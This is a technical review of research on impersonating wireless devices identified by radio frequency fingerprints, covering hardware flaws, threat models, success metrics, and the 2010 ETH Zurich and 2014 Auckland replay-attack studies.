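# What an attacker must know to impersonate a device identified by its radio fingerprint

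## How a radio fingerprint is formed and what a threat model has to state

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter from small irregularities in its signal, whatever message the signal carries. The irregularities come from the transmitter's electronics, because no two copies of an analogue circuit are manufactured exactly alike, and their pattern is the device's radio fingerprint. In the 1990s American mobile operators used these patterns to catch cloned phones, which sent a stolen identity number from a different radio. Much current research concerns the Internet of Things, which connects cheap devices such as sensors and meters. Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security*, give the usual reason, which is that cryptographic authentication takes a lot of computation and these devices have little to spare.

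A fingerprinting system consists of a receiver, some signal processing and a trained classifier, which together decide which device sent a signal. If the system guards a network, its decisions have to be reliable even when someone is trying to make them wrong. Impersonation means making the system accept a signal as coming from an authorised device, usually one the attacker has chosen in advance, called the target device. The receiver the attacker has to deceive is the victim receiver. Researchers have published impersonation attempts since at least 2010, and the attackers they assume vary widely, from some with a complete copy of the classifier to others with only a radio and somewhere to listen from.

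### How hardware marks a signal

A radio sends data by imposing it on a carrier, a steady wave at an assigned frequency. The oscillator that generates the carrier never runs at exactly that frequency, and the difference is called the carrier frequency offset. The oscillator's timing also jitters slightly, an effect called phase noise.

A mixer then shifts the data signal up to the carrier frequency. Many digital radios do this on two parallel branches, in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q), whose carriers should be equally strong and a quarter of a cycle apart. In a real mixer, one branch is slightly stronger or the spacing is slightly off. This I/Q imbalance adds a faint mirror image of the signal. Some of the carrier can also leak through the mixer, which adds a constant offset to the signal.

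The power amplifier comes last. Near the top of its range, doubling the input less than doubles the output, so the amplifier flattens the signal's peaks by a slightly different amount in each unit.

These flaws don't stop the message from getting through. Manufacturers could reduce them by building to tighter tolerances, but the extra production cost often makes that impractical, according to *Physical-Layer Identification (Advanced)*, a Tampere University course page. *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the flaws don't simply add up, because each component reshapes the traces left by earlier ones. For example, an amplifier's distortion can interact with I/Q imbalance, and a filter can suppress one trace while preserving another.

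### Enrolment and identification

The classifier has to be trained on devices' signals before it can recognise them. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes the usual two phases. When a device first joins the network, the access point records its signals for a period, and those recordings, labelled with the device's name, become training data. Later, when a transmitter asks to connect, the access point records its signal, runs the trained classifier on it, and admits or refuses the transmitter based on the result. The system may search all enrolled devices for the best match, or only check whether the signal fits the device the sender claims to be.

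Systems differ in what they feed to the classifier. The access point in that study passes on the raw received samples. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, first synchronise and normalise the signal, remove the carrier frequency offset, extract the start of the packet, and convert the result into a channel-resistant feature, which is designed to stay the same when the channel changes. The channel is everything that alters a signal between the transmitting and receiving antennas, such as reflections, fading and movement. The carrier frequency offset may therefore be a large part of the fingerprint in one system and absent from another, and an attacker who copies it perfectly gains something only against the first system.

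Designers must also choose how the system handles unenrolled devices. A closed-set classifier must give every signal the name of some enrolled device. An open-set classifier can reject a signal as unknown by comparing a score with a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Performance is usually measured by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts unenrolled devices as often as it wrongly rejects enrolled ones. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026) reports that under strong signal conditions at the best test location, this rate ranged from 0.2% to 4.8%, depending on the rogue device. At two other locations, performance was significantly worse for every rogue device and every method tested.

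### The observed fingerprint depends on the receiver

Zhang and colleagues write the whole path from circuit to classifier as a chain of functions. Suppose the transmitter has $M$ components in a row. Call the clean input signal $x_0$, and let $\mathcal{F}_m^{\theta_m}$ stand for what component $m$ does to the signal passing through it, where $\theta_m$ describes that component's particular flaws. The transmitted waveform is then

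$$x_M = \left(\mathcal{F}_M^{\theta_M} \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{F}_1^{\theta_1}\right)(x_0),$$

where the small circles mean that each component works on the output of the one before it.

The intrinsic fingerprint is $z_T = \Phi_T(x_M)$. The function $\Phi_T$ strips out whatever depends on the job the radio is doing, such as the payload, the modulation and the transmit power, and keeps what depends on the device. It is a device for analysis, and the notation carries no promise that anybody can measure $z_T$ directly. What a receiver gets is the observed fingerprint:

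$$\hat{z}_R = \Phi_R\left[\mathcal{R}^{\psi}\left(\mathcal{H}^{h}(x_M) + n\right)\right].$$

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. $\mathcal{H}^{h}$ is the effect of the channel in its current condition, $h$. Noise and interference, $n$, are then added. $\mathcal{R}^{\psi}$ is the effect of the receiver's hardware and front-end processing, with parameters $\psi$, and $\Phi_R$ extracts features for the classifier. The classifier's only input is $\hat{z}_R$.

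Carrier frequency gives the simplest example of the difference between a transmitter's intrinsic offset and the offset a receiver measures. Suppose a transmitter has an intrinsic offset of 5 kHz above nominal. A receiver measures incoming frequencies against its own oscillator, so it registers only the difference between the two. If the receiver's oscillator is 1 kHz high, the measured offset is 4 kHz, and if it is 1 kHz low, the measured offset is 6 kHz.

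Suppose an attacker has the first receiver and the victim has the second. If the attacker takes the 4 kHz reading at face value and transmits 4 kHz above nominal, the victim's receiver will read 5 kHz, but it reads 6 kHz for the genuine device. This 1 kHz error would occur even with a perfect transmitter, which the attacker does not have.

I/Q imbalance is harder to untangle, because there the two radios' flaws multiply. In the signal model of *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, the received signal contains the original scaled by $\eta$ and its mirror image scaled by $\kappa$, with

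$$\eta = \alpha_R\alpha_T + \beta_R\beta_T^*, \qquad \kappa = \alpha_R\beta_T + \beta_R\alpha_T^*.$$

Here $\alpha_T$ and $\beta_T$ describe the transmitter's imbalance, $\alpha_R$ and $\beta_R$ describe the receiver's, and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. Every term is a product of one number from each radio, so the fingerprint depends on both. The usual reason for thinking that a replayed recording will not fool a receiver is that the replaying device adds its own flaws to the signal.

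### What it would mean to be unforgeable

Zhang and colleagues name four properties that a fingerprint needs before it can be trusted as evidence of identity. The first, uniqueness, concerns the intrinsic fingerprint, because no classifier can separate two practically identical transmitters in a principled way. The other three, stability, distinguishability and unforgeability, concern the observed fingerprint. Stability requires readings of the same device to stay close together as conditions vary, and distinguishability requires readings of different devices to stay apart. The channel and the receiver can make readings of intrinsically different devices overlap. A classifier may also separate devices only because each one stood in a different part of the room during enrolment, in which case its accuracy is not evidence about their hardware.

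In this framework, unforgeability is defined at the victim receiver. A fingerprint is unforgeable if an attacker cannot reliably produce signals whose observed fingerprints the system accepts as those of a legitimate device. The attacker does not need to rebuild the target's circuits, only to get $\hat{z}_R$ inside the acceptance region, the range of readings that the system attributes to the target device. That region cannot be arbitrarily small, because the genuine device's readings must also stay inside it as weather and temperature change.

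The definition makes the attacker's job easier in one respect, because many different waveforms may work. But the attacker may still have to observe the target, estimate its features, synthesise a signal, send it through an imperfect transmitter and an uncertain channel, and have it survive the victim receiver's processing. Errors arise at each step, and later steps can amplify them. Zhang and colleagues call the standard for success "stable hitting", which means the forged signals must land in the region repeatedly and controllably, across packets, times and channels.

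The framework is conceptual. It assigns no probability to a successful forgery, and the claim that errors can accumulate along the chain is not backed by a measurement showing that they accumulate enough to stop an attacker. Whether they do depends on the attacker. The authors object to grouping together attackers who replay recordings, attackers who use another unit of the same model, and attackers who can adjust each attempt based on the result of the last, because they pose quite different risks.

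### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and equipment. The goal matters first because some goals are much easier to achieve than others. In untargeted misclassification, the attacker succeeds if the system identifies the transmitter as any wrong device. Impersonating one chosen device is harder. Threat models in this field do not always distinguish between these goals. For example, "impersonate an authorised device" could mean either.

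A threat model must also state the stage at which the attack happens. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks during training, where the attacker corrupts the data or the model, from attacks on a model already in use. Impersonation is normally the second kind, though an attacker can prepare for it earlier. In *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, the attacker listens during enrolment and transmits during identification, but cannot add false data to the training set or control the channel between the access point and the legitimate devices.

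The standard terms for an attacker's knowledge of the classifier are white-box, black-box and grey-box. In NIST's taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the learned parameters, or knowing the model but not its training data. The white-box case is seldom realistic, but it is used to test how a system performs against the worst adversary it could face.

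Authors do not keep to these definitions. Ma and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim system, but Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, describe the traditional black-box attacker as one who can read the classifier's output scores. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025) calls its setting white-box but gives the attacker only "partial knowledge of the legitimate system", which would be grey-box by the NIST definition.

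The larger problem is that the labels, even when used carefully, describe only what an attacker knows about a model. That is adequate when the attacker can edit the classifier's input directly, as with an image file. A radio attacker sends a waveform, which passes through most of the chain above before reaching the classifier. White-box knowledge covers the classifier and perhaps the feature extraction $\Phi_R$, but not the victim receiver's parameters $\psi$, the channel condition $h$, or the flaws of the attacker's own transmitter. In the collusion study, for example, the attacker knows the classifier's structure and parameters but not the receiver's channel conditions or exactly what the attacking hardware does to a signal.

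For this reason, Albousayri and Hamdaoui consider the three box labels insufficient and grade attackers by their access to the victim receiver as well as to the classifier. Feng and Sehatbakhsh (2025) go further in *To See or Not to See*, listing eight assumptions behind an attack on a fingerprinting system. These include physical access to the trusted receiver, access to its database, and whether the channel was absent, simulated or real, recorded separately for training and testing. Their options allow 864 combinations, many of which would make little sense, but the label "white-box" or "black-box" specifies only one of the eight assumptions.

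A threat model should state separately what feedback the attacker receives, because an attacker who knows nothing at the start may be able to learn from it. Each attempt might return a full set of scores, or only an acceptance or refusal. Tampere University describes "hill-climbing" attacks, in which an attacker repeatedly sends slightly altered signals and keeps the changes that improve the match, and notes that systems that do not limit the number of attempts are exposed to these attacks.

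Finally, a threat model has to state what equipment the attacker has. An ordinary device of the same model as the target has fixed manufacturing flaws. A software-defined radio, which produces and processes signals largely in software, gives the attacker far more control over the waveform, but the signal still passes through analogue parts that have their own flaws.

### How to count a success

Two experiments with the same threat model can test different things. In a direct injection test, the experimenter feeds attack samples into the classifier without any radio transmission. In an over-the-air test, a transmitter sends the attack signal across a real channel and the victim receiver's hardware picks it up. Direct injection leaves out the attacker's transmitter, the channel $\mathcal{H}^{h}$ and the receiver hardware $\mathcal{R}^{\psi}$. It can also bypass the signal processing. Ma and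 colleagues add their disturbance after that step, and say this represents the worst case for the defender.

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) already treated attacks with direct access to a signal classifier separately from attacks sent over the air, which receiver effects can spoil. Few later studies seem to have followed its example. In 2025, Feng and Sehatbakhsh judged existing attacks on fingerprinting "largely unrealistic" because most ran only in simulation and needed a lot of access to the model.

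The basic measure is a success rate over $N$ test signals. For a targeted attack it is the share of signals to which the classifier gives the target's name,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the name given to signal $i$ and the bracket counts 1 if the two names agree and 0 if they do not. For untargeted misclassification, the count is of signals whose name differs from that of the true sender.

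An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the rate expected by chance. A closed-set classifier assigns every signal to one of its $K$ enrolled devices. If an attacker's signals are not tailored to a particular target, the success rates for the $K$ possible targets add up to 100%, so their average is $1/K$. This is 8.3% with 12 devices and 3.2% with 31. A targeted success rate of 40% would therefore be roughly five times chance with 12 devices and twelve times chance with 31.

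The $1/K$ figure is an average, and classifiers do not spread their mistakes evenly. In *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, a change of time and place caused the classifier to mistake one device for one specific other device nearly every time. An attacker whose target is a device that the classifier often picks by mistake can far exceed $1/K$ without any skill. Reporting results for each target would reveal this.

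Untargeted misclassification can often succeed by chance. A classifier reduced to random guessing among ten devices is wrong 90% of the time, so a 90% success rate means that the attack has destroyed the classifier's information, not that the attacker can steer its output. An outsider who only wants to be taken for any one of the listed devices has an even easier task, since any signal will succeed against a closed-set classifier with no threshold.

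Studies of open-set systems need to report both how often the system accepts strangers and how often it rejects enrolled devices, since a system can avoid accepting any stranger by rejecting every device. The threshold also has to keep working as fingerprints drift over days. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), which concerns the transmitters that ships use to broadcast their identity, observes that most earlier open-set studies report accuracy or a similar overall score without such a threshold. A system that rejects strangers may still confuse its own enrolled devices, which matters if the impostor is one of them.

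A forged signal usually also has to carry a message that the receiver can decode. The bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that arrive wrong, shows whether it does. Albousayri and Hamdaoui complain that several earlier attack studies reported success rates without it. If a signal passes for the target's but the receiver cannot decode it, it may disrupt a network, but it will not get a false command accepted.

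Most published rates also count single packets, whereas stable hitting requires repeated success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system accepts half of an attacker's packets and requires five acceptances in a row. If the packets succeed or fail independently, the attacker gets through about 3% of the time. If the outcome depends on something that doesn't change between packets, such as where the attacker is standing, the success rate could be closer to 50%, even though the per-packet average is the same.

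## Knowing the features or only recording the signal: the ETH Zurich study of 2010

*Attacks on Physical-layer Identification* (Danev, Luecken, Capkun and Defrawy, 2010) is one of the earliest impersonation studies with an explicit threat model. It compares two attackers. One knows which features the fingerprinting system measures and how it compares them. The other knows neither, and only records the target device's signal and replays it. Danev's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *Physical-layer Identification of Wireless Devices* (2011), describes the experiments at length.

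### What each attacker knows and lacks

Danev calls the first method feature replay. The attacker makes a new signal and adjusts it until the features the system uses resemble the target's. This requires knowing the features, the exact way the system extracts them, the matching rule and the decision rule. The second method, signal replay, requires none of this knowledge, because an accurate enough copy of the whole signal will contain the right features.

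Both attackers can measure the target's transmissions and build their own fingerprinting system to practise on. They cannot read the reference fingerprints stored at enrolment, and the only feedback they can get is acceptance or refusal. In NIST's terms, the first attacker is therefore grey-box, despite knowing the whole procedure, and the second is black-box.

Feature replay also lets an attacker send any message, while a replayed recording can only repeat its original one. A protocol that refuses repeated messages would therefore stop a replayed recording. Danev suggests that an attacker could also join recorded and newly made parts of a signal, but the experiments replayed only whole packets.

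The missing reference fingerprints rule out another kind of attack. In *Towards a Framework for Evaluating the Security of Physical-Layer Identification Systems*, Gerdes, Mina and Daniels (2012) point out that a signal need not resemble the target's if the matching rule is weak. If a system adds up the differences between the measured and stored features without removing their signs, large errors in opposite directions cancel, and a signal that is wrong in every feature can pass. To exploit this, an attacker must know the rule, the stored reference and the threshold. At the time, the three authors knew of no demonstration of this attack against a fingerprinting system.

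### Two fingerprinting systems

Danev and colleagues attacked two systems that use different parts of the signal. The modulation-based system came from earlier research on Wi-Fi, where it had told apart more than 100 network cards with over 99% accuracy. It relies on the fact that a digital radio encodes data as a small set of points on a plane, whose axes are the I and Q branches. A real transmitter places these points slightly wrong. The system measures five features:

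- the carrier frequency offset, which separates devices best;
- how closely the packet's synchronisation sequence matches the ideal one;
- how far the centre of the pattern of points has shifted;
- the average error in the points' magnitude;
- the average error in their phase, or angle.

The transient-based system uses only about the first 125 nanoseconds of a packet, while the transmitter is switching on, and compares the frequency content of these signals. Danev had tested it on 50 sensor nodes of a single model, and the equal error rate was 0.24% when each fingerprint combined 50 signals and the nodes stayed in place.

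The modulation tests used three software-defined radios of one type as the genuine devices. For feature replay, the attacker used a fourth radio of the same type. For signal replay, the attacker used a high-end arbitrary waveform generator, a laboratory instrument that turns a list of numbers directly into a radio signal. The victim receiver was a laboratory signal analyser taking 40 billion samples a second. The transient tests used three commercial sensor nodes as the genuine devices instead.

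### Matching two features, then three

The modulation-based system averaged five packets into a fingerprint, measured its distance from the stored reference, and accepted it if the distance fell below a threshold. Danev set the threshold at the equal error rate, which was 0% because the three genuine devices were easy to tell apart. The researchers also tried two closed-set classifiers. K-nearest neighbours matches a fingerprint to a device using the most similar training examples, and a support vector machine separates devices by the widest possible margin.

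| Attack | Accepted at the threshold | Named as target, nearest neighbours (k = 5) | Named as target, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature replay, two features | about 40% | 62% | 100% |
| Feature replay, three features | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Signal replay, high-end generator | distances overlap the genuine device's | 100% | 100% |

The two features in the first row are the frequency offset and the shift of the centre. Also matching the phase error raised acceptance from about 40% to 98%. The attacker never matched the other two features. The researchers could not control the synchronisation feature predictably, and changing the magnitude error also changed the centre. The attacker therefore did not need to copy the full radio fingerprint, even though the system used all five features.

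In the first row, the same imperfect forgery succeeded 40%, 62% or 100% of the time, depending on the system's decision rule. According to Danev, the 100% rate arose because a support vector machine trained on three well-separated devices leaves a lot of empty space around each one, so a forged signal only has to land on the right side of a distant boundary. More devices would fill that space, and the attacker might then have to match more features. The chance rate with three devices is also high, at one third.

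A stricter threshold helped against the weaker, two-feature forgery. The system could reject 80% of those forged signals while refusing only slightly more genuine ones than before. It was a poor defence against the three-feature forgery, because halving the threshold stopped every forged signal but also rejected half of the genuine device's signals.

The signals that matched three features were on average somewhat farther from the reference than the genuine device's, which Danev attributes to the two unmatched features. Replayed signals showed no such gap. The researchers recorded 20 packets from the target and sent each twice, and all 40 transmissions scored within the genuine device's range. The replay attacker, who knew nothing about the system, thus did slightly better than the feature-matching attacker, who knew almost everything about it. The replay attacker also had a far better transmitter.

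### Why replay worked over a cable and failed over the air

Signal replay, however, worked against the transient-based system only when the generator was connected to the receiver by cable. The receiver could not distinguish those recorded transients from the originals. When the generator sent the same recordings over the air, the system rejected them as coming from an unknown device.

The generator was good enough, so the researchers examined the channel. They simulated the effect of different channels on the original transients, and the system rejected all the altered signals. The frequency content that the system measured depended on both the device and the path between it and the receiver.

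A little notation makes the problem clearer. Let $X(f)$ be the frequency content of the target's transient as it leaves the antenna, and let $H_{TV}(f)$ be the effect of the channel from the target to the victim receiver. Ignoring noise and equipment flaws, the receiver learns to expect

$$Y_{\text{genuine}}(f) = H_{TV}(f)\,X(f).$$

An attacker standing elsewhere records the target through one channel, $H_{TA}$, and replays the recording through another, $H_{AV}$. The receiver then gets

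$$Y_{\text{replay}}(f) = H_{AV}(f)\,H_{TA}(f)\,X(f).$$

The target's contribution, $X(f)$, is the same in both lines. The replay succeeds only if the two channels on the attacker's route combine to resemble the single channel on the genuine route, and there is no reason to expect that in a room full of reflections. A cable avoids the problem because its effect is fixed and nearly the same at every frequency. Gerdes and colleagues add that the recordings in the cable test came from the fingerprinting system itself, so they already contained the right channel.

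The modulation features survived replay over the air because they depend much less on the signal's path. Reflections barely change a carrier frequency, and a Wi-Fi receiver estimates the channel from a known sequence in each packet. Danev concludes that the less a fingerprint depends on location, the easier it is to impersonate from anywhere.

The transient-based system resisted replay, but it also failed to recognise genuine devices reliably after they moved. When fingerprints were enrolled at 10 metres and tested at 40, the equal error rate rose to 38%. Turning a node's antenna by 45 degrees gave 39%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on signals from three antenna angles did not help. The system was checking that a known device was still in a known place, so its rejection of a replay from another place is weak evidence that the hardware's own pattern is hard to forge.

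### What further access would change

Danev describes two ways to avoid the effects of the channel, both of which require access that the attacker lacks in the basic threat model. An attacker who gets hold of the target device can measure its signal by cable, before it reaches the antenna. The attacker can then transmit from the place where the device normally stands, so that the replay travels the same route as the genuine signal.

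The other way is to compromise the victim receiver, or record signals at its location, and learn what the target looks like from there. The attacker must still work out the channel and correct for it. From any other position, this correction normally requires information from the receiver, so Danev judges that dependable impersonation would be difficult "without receiver cooperation". These arguments rest on analysis, and the thesis reports no successful over-the-air test of either method.

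The researchers also tried a cruder approach on the transient-based system. They fitted external antennas to three sensor nodes from outside the enrolled set and turned each antenna to seven positions, hoping that one of the 21 resulting signals would resemble that of one of the 50 enrolled nodes. Danev calls this hill-climbing and concludes that it could work if the system builds fingerprints from five signals or fewer. In the reported results, however, the system would have refused the attack even with five signals, since the attack on the most exposed node reached a distance of 21.6 against a threshold of 16.0. With 50 signals, the distance was 42.7 and the threshold 3.0.

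The experimenters could also see all of these distances. An attacker who sees only acceptances and refusals cannot tell how close a refused attempt came, and so cannot tell whether changes to the signal are improving it until an attempt is accepted.

### How far the results reach

Three genuine devices are too few to show how a large network would fare. Danev gives the same caution about the 0% error rate, and presents the results only as evidence that an attacker can get below the system's threshold.

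The replay tests also took place under very favourable channel conditions. The signal was sent over the air, but the attacker's antenna and the victim receiver's stood only 30 centimetres apart on the same platform. The researchers chose this distance to keep the signal strong while avoiding the distortions that occur when antennas are almost touching. The tests do not meet the "stable hitting" standard of Zhang and colleagues, which requires success across different times and channels.

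The attacker also had a less obvious advantage in how the target's features were measured. According to Gerdes and colleagues, the researchers programmed the attacking radio to produce those features "as measured by, and at" the fingerprinting system. Under the threat model, the attacker has only a copy of that system, which would give slightly different readings, like the two receivers in the carrier-frequency example. The 98% result leaves out this error because it describes an attacker whose measurements agree perfectly with the fingerprinting system's. The laboratory-grade receiver also hid a further difficulty, which researchers in Auckland studied in 2014 with cheap receivers.

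The modulation-based system used five hand-chosen features, so an attacker who knows them has five values to match. A neural network trained on raw samples provides no such list, so the feature-replay result does not directly apply to it. An attacker does not need the list to replay a signal, and a 2025 study tested whether signal replay fools a deep-learning system.

### The parallel study by Edman and Yener

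Edman and Yener (2009) independently attacked the same modulation-based approach, targeting three laptops, and had less success. They used one type of software-defined radio both to attack and to run the fingerprinting system. Gerdes and colleagues report that signals with imitated features succeeded 75% of the time and replayed signals 55%, and Danev gives the same range. The 55% rate is less than twice the 33% expected by chance with three laptops.

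Danev offers several reasons for the gap. The ETH Zurich team measured signals with a far more precise instrument and replayed them with a far better generator. Edman and Yener also left out some of the most useful features, including the synchronisation feature, so they attacked a slightly different system.

The better generator convincingly explains the replay results, because it added almost no flaws to the recordings. The other explanations are weaker. A more precise victim receiver ought to detect more of an impostor's errors, and a system with fewer features ought to be easier to fool. Precision would help the attacker only if the attacker could use the same measurements to tune the forgery, as Gerdes and colleagues describe. The targets may also matter, since the ETH Zurich attacker imitated radios of its own type, while Edman and Yener's imitated laptops. Gerdes and colleagues attribute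 the difference in results to the threat models and the "vastly different hardware". No experiment has tested these possible causes separately.

Which method worked better is more informative than the rates. Edman and Yener did better by imitating features than by replaying recordings with an ordinary software-defined radio, whereas Danev and colleagues did at least as well by replaying with a high-end generator. Knowledge of the system seems to have most helped the attacker with the poorer transmitter, who could use it to correct the errors that mattered and ignore the rest.

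### How much the equipment has to cost

An attacker who uses equipment to make up for not knowing the features may not need expensive equipment. Gerdes and colleagues simulated generators of decreasing quality against a fingerprinting system for wired network cards. A generator with a much lower sampling rate and resolution than the system's own receiver was enough to defeat it. But they assumed a perfect channel, which they call a best case for the attacker.

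*Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020) describes an attack with a software-defined radio on a different Wi-Fi fingerprinting scheme in an office building. The attacker sent 1,000 packets from each of many positions and could impersonate a legitimate user even from behind a 30-centimetre reinforced concrete wall. Impersonation therefore does not always require the short distance used in the ETH Zurich laboratory, although the result does not show whether this holds for fingerprints based on transients.

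The size and shape of an attacker's equipment can be a bigger obstacle than its price. Danev conjectures that a high-end generator could also replay the radio fingerprints of the chips in electronic passports. But a border officer expects a passport, and it is unclear how an attacker would present a laboratory instrument instead. The officer's reader can also hold the document in a fixed position, which removes most of the channel problem for the genuine device. Danev therefore supports fingerprinting for detecting cloned documents but advises against relying on the tested methods to detect intruders in wireless networks.

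The thesis left open whether a system could recognise a replayed signal as a replay, instead of only checking how well it matches the target. *SATversary* (2025), a study of satellite fingerprinting, found that attackers with off-the-shelf radios can defeat such systems, but that a trained model can detect spoofed and replayed signals even from transmitters it was not trained on.

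## What the receiver's own hardware adds: the Auckland study of 2014

The ETH Zurich team received every signal with a laboratory instrument that hardly distorts it. Most real networks have cheap receivers, whose flaws alter a signal before the fingerprinting system measures it. In *Analysis of impersonation attacks on systems using RF fingerprinting and low-end receivers* (2013), Rehman, Sowerby and Coghill of the University of Auckland examined how those flaws affect an impersonation attack. The paper appeared online in July 2013 and in print in 2014.

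### Seven cheap radios on both sides

In this threat model, the attacker's equipment is no better than the defender's. The attacker may use either signal replay or feature replay, but the experiments tested only signal replay.

Both sides used low-cost software-defined radios with the same model of transceiver board. The seven boards came from one manufacturer but included three hardware revisions. Rehman and colleagues call this the worst case, because radios built from similar parts are hard to tell apart. Each board has separate circuits for transmitting and receiving, and no board's receiver had to identify that board's own transmitter. The attacker used board 7 in one experiment and board 3 in another.

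The boards transmitted the preamble of a Wi-Fi packet, a fixed training sequence lasting 16 microseconds, in an office where other wireless devices were active. The radio fingerprint was the share of the preamble's power at each frequency,

$$\psi(k) = \frac{|Y(k)|^2}{\sum_{j}|Y(j)|^2},$$

where $Y(k)$ is the received preamble's component at the $k$-th frequency. Each receiver built its fingerprints from its own recordings. A nearest-neighbours classifier, like one of those in the ETH Zurich study, then compared each new signal with the three most similar examples.

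The receivers differed in accuracy even without an attacker. When the signal was about 30 times stronger than the noise (15 decibels), receiver 4 identified board 1 correctly 94% of the time. The other receivers were correct between 30% and 80% of the time.

### Which receivers the replay fooled

The attacker used the same board to record the legitimate transmitters' signals and replay them. Each victim receiver could identify five legitimate transmitters and collected 10,000 replayed signals for each. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the receiver identified more than half of these signals as the target's.

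Whether an impersonation succeeded depended on the receiver, even when the attacker and the target stayed the same. Board 7 impersonated board 1 at receiver 4 but failed at receiver 5. Board 3 succeeded against boards 1 and 7 at receivers 1 and 2, and failed at the others. Its success at receiver 1 must have been against board 7, since no receiver had to identify its own board.

An attack that fails under this rule can still be a threat. With five enrolled devices, chance would give an average success rate of 20%, yet an attack that got 45% of its packets through would count as a failure. The classifier was also closed-set, so it identified even a failed forgery as some other authorised device.

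Receiver 4 accepted the replayed version of board 1 even though it was the best at recognising the genuine board. Rehman and colleagues suggest that if a target's fingerprint is very different from everyone else's, a quite inaccurate forgery can still resemble the target more than it resembles any other device. Danev made the same point about the empty space around three radios with well-separated fingerprints. A few successful attacks are too little evidence to say whether accurate receivers are generally easier to fool.

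### How the receiver becomes part of the fingerprint

Rehman and colleagues compare a receiver's front end, the analogue circuits that first handle the signal, to a distorting filter. A simple calculation shows how such a filter could affect a replay. Ignore noise and the channel, and let $|X(f)|^2$ be the power that the target transmits at frequency $f$. Let $|R_V(f)|^2$ be the victim receiver's effect on that power, and $|A(f)|^2$ the combined effect of the attacker's receiver and transmitter. Before normalisation, the victim receiver measures

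$$P_{\text{genuine}}(f) = |R_V(f)|^2\,|X(f)|^2, \qquad P_{\text{replay}}(f) = |R_V(f)|^2\,|A(f)|^2\,|X(f)|^2.$$

The error in the replayed signal is the difference between the two:

$$P_{\text{replay}}(f) - P_{\text{genuine}}(f) = |R_V(f)|^2\,|X(f)|^2\left(|A(f)|^2 - 1\right).$$

The attacker's equipment causes the error, but the victim's receiver determines how much the error matters at each frequency. A receiver that weakens the frequencies where the error is largest will hide much of the error that another receiver may expose. Real front ends also distort signals in ways that no filter can describe, such as I/Q imbalance.

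According to Rehman and colleagues, the attacker probably does not know the flaws of the victim receiver or of the attacker's own receiver and transmitter. Not knowing the victim receiver's flaws is most serious for an attacker who imitates features, as in the carrier-frequency example. An attacker who replays recordings does not aim for particular feature values, but cannot predict which receivers will detect the errors in the replayed signal.

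The authors conclude that receiver flaws lower the success rate of impersonation. They did not repeat the attack against a high-end receiver, so their experiment better supports the narrower claim that success varies between receivers. The channel may also explain some of the variation. Rehman's thesis, *Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for Low-end Wireless Devices* (2014), found that simulated fading had only a limited effect on accuracy, but that result concerns the recognition of genuine devices.

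Later work gives less reason to rely on this protection. In the study by Albousayri and Hamdaoui, the attacker had a separate receiver of the same model as the victim's and still succeeded more than 97% of the time in direct injection tests with 12 devices.

### Why a model trained on one receiver fails on another

If the receiver contributes to the fingerprint, this causes problems for legitimate operators as well as attackers. Rehman, Sowerby and colleagues (2014), in *Portability of an RF fingerprint of a wireless transmitter*, examined whether one receiver could use fingerprints created by another, as researchers generally believed. The thesis reports that a cheap receiver is likely to misidentify transmitters when it uses fingerprints created by another receiver, even a high-end instrument.

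Operators have good reason to want fingerprints that work across receivers. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) mentions receivers that fail or need replacing, and trained models that have to move to new equipment. Retraining on labelled recordings from each new receiver would solve the problem, but collecting those recordings takes time and money.

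A classifier learns boundaries between devices from signals measured at one receiver. A new receiver shifts the measurements, but the learned boundaries don't move with them. Measurements from different devices can also merge. In one example from *Exploiting Radio Frequency Fingerprints for Device Identification* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), six transmitters formed clear clusters at the training receiver, but three of them overlapped heavily at the new one.

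Yang and colleagues measured the loss on WiSig, a public collection of Wi-Fi signals, and on recordings they made themselves with HackRF radios, a cheap software-defined model. For each set, the ranges below run from the worst to the best of six receiver pairings.

| Recordings | Transmitters | Chance | Accuracy at new receiver, model unchanged | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSig | 6 | 17% | 22–72% | 64–99.7% |
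| HackRF | 4 | 25% | 47–63% | 67–93% |

In the worst WiSig pairing, the unchanged model was barely better than guessing. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the channel, because the WiSig receivers were in different places, although the recordings had already been corrected for channel effects.

### How far the new methods recover the loss

Yang and colleagues' method needs no labelled signals from the new receiver. The old model predicts which device sent each signal, adjusts its feature extraction to fit those predictions, and then predicts again. In the main tests, the method also uses the fact that every device sent the same number of signals, which makes the model less likely to assign most of them to a few devices.

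The quality of the guesses limits the result. For the case of two devices, the authors prove that, with high probability,

$$\epsilon_{\text{adapted}} \le 2\,\epsilon_{\text{guess}} + c,$$

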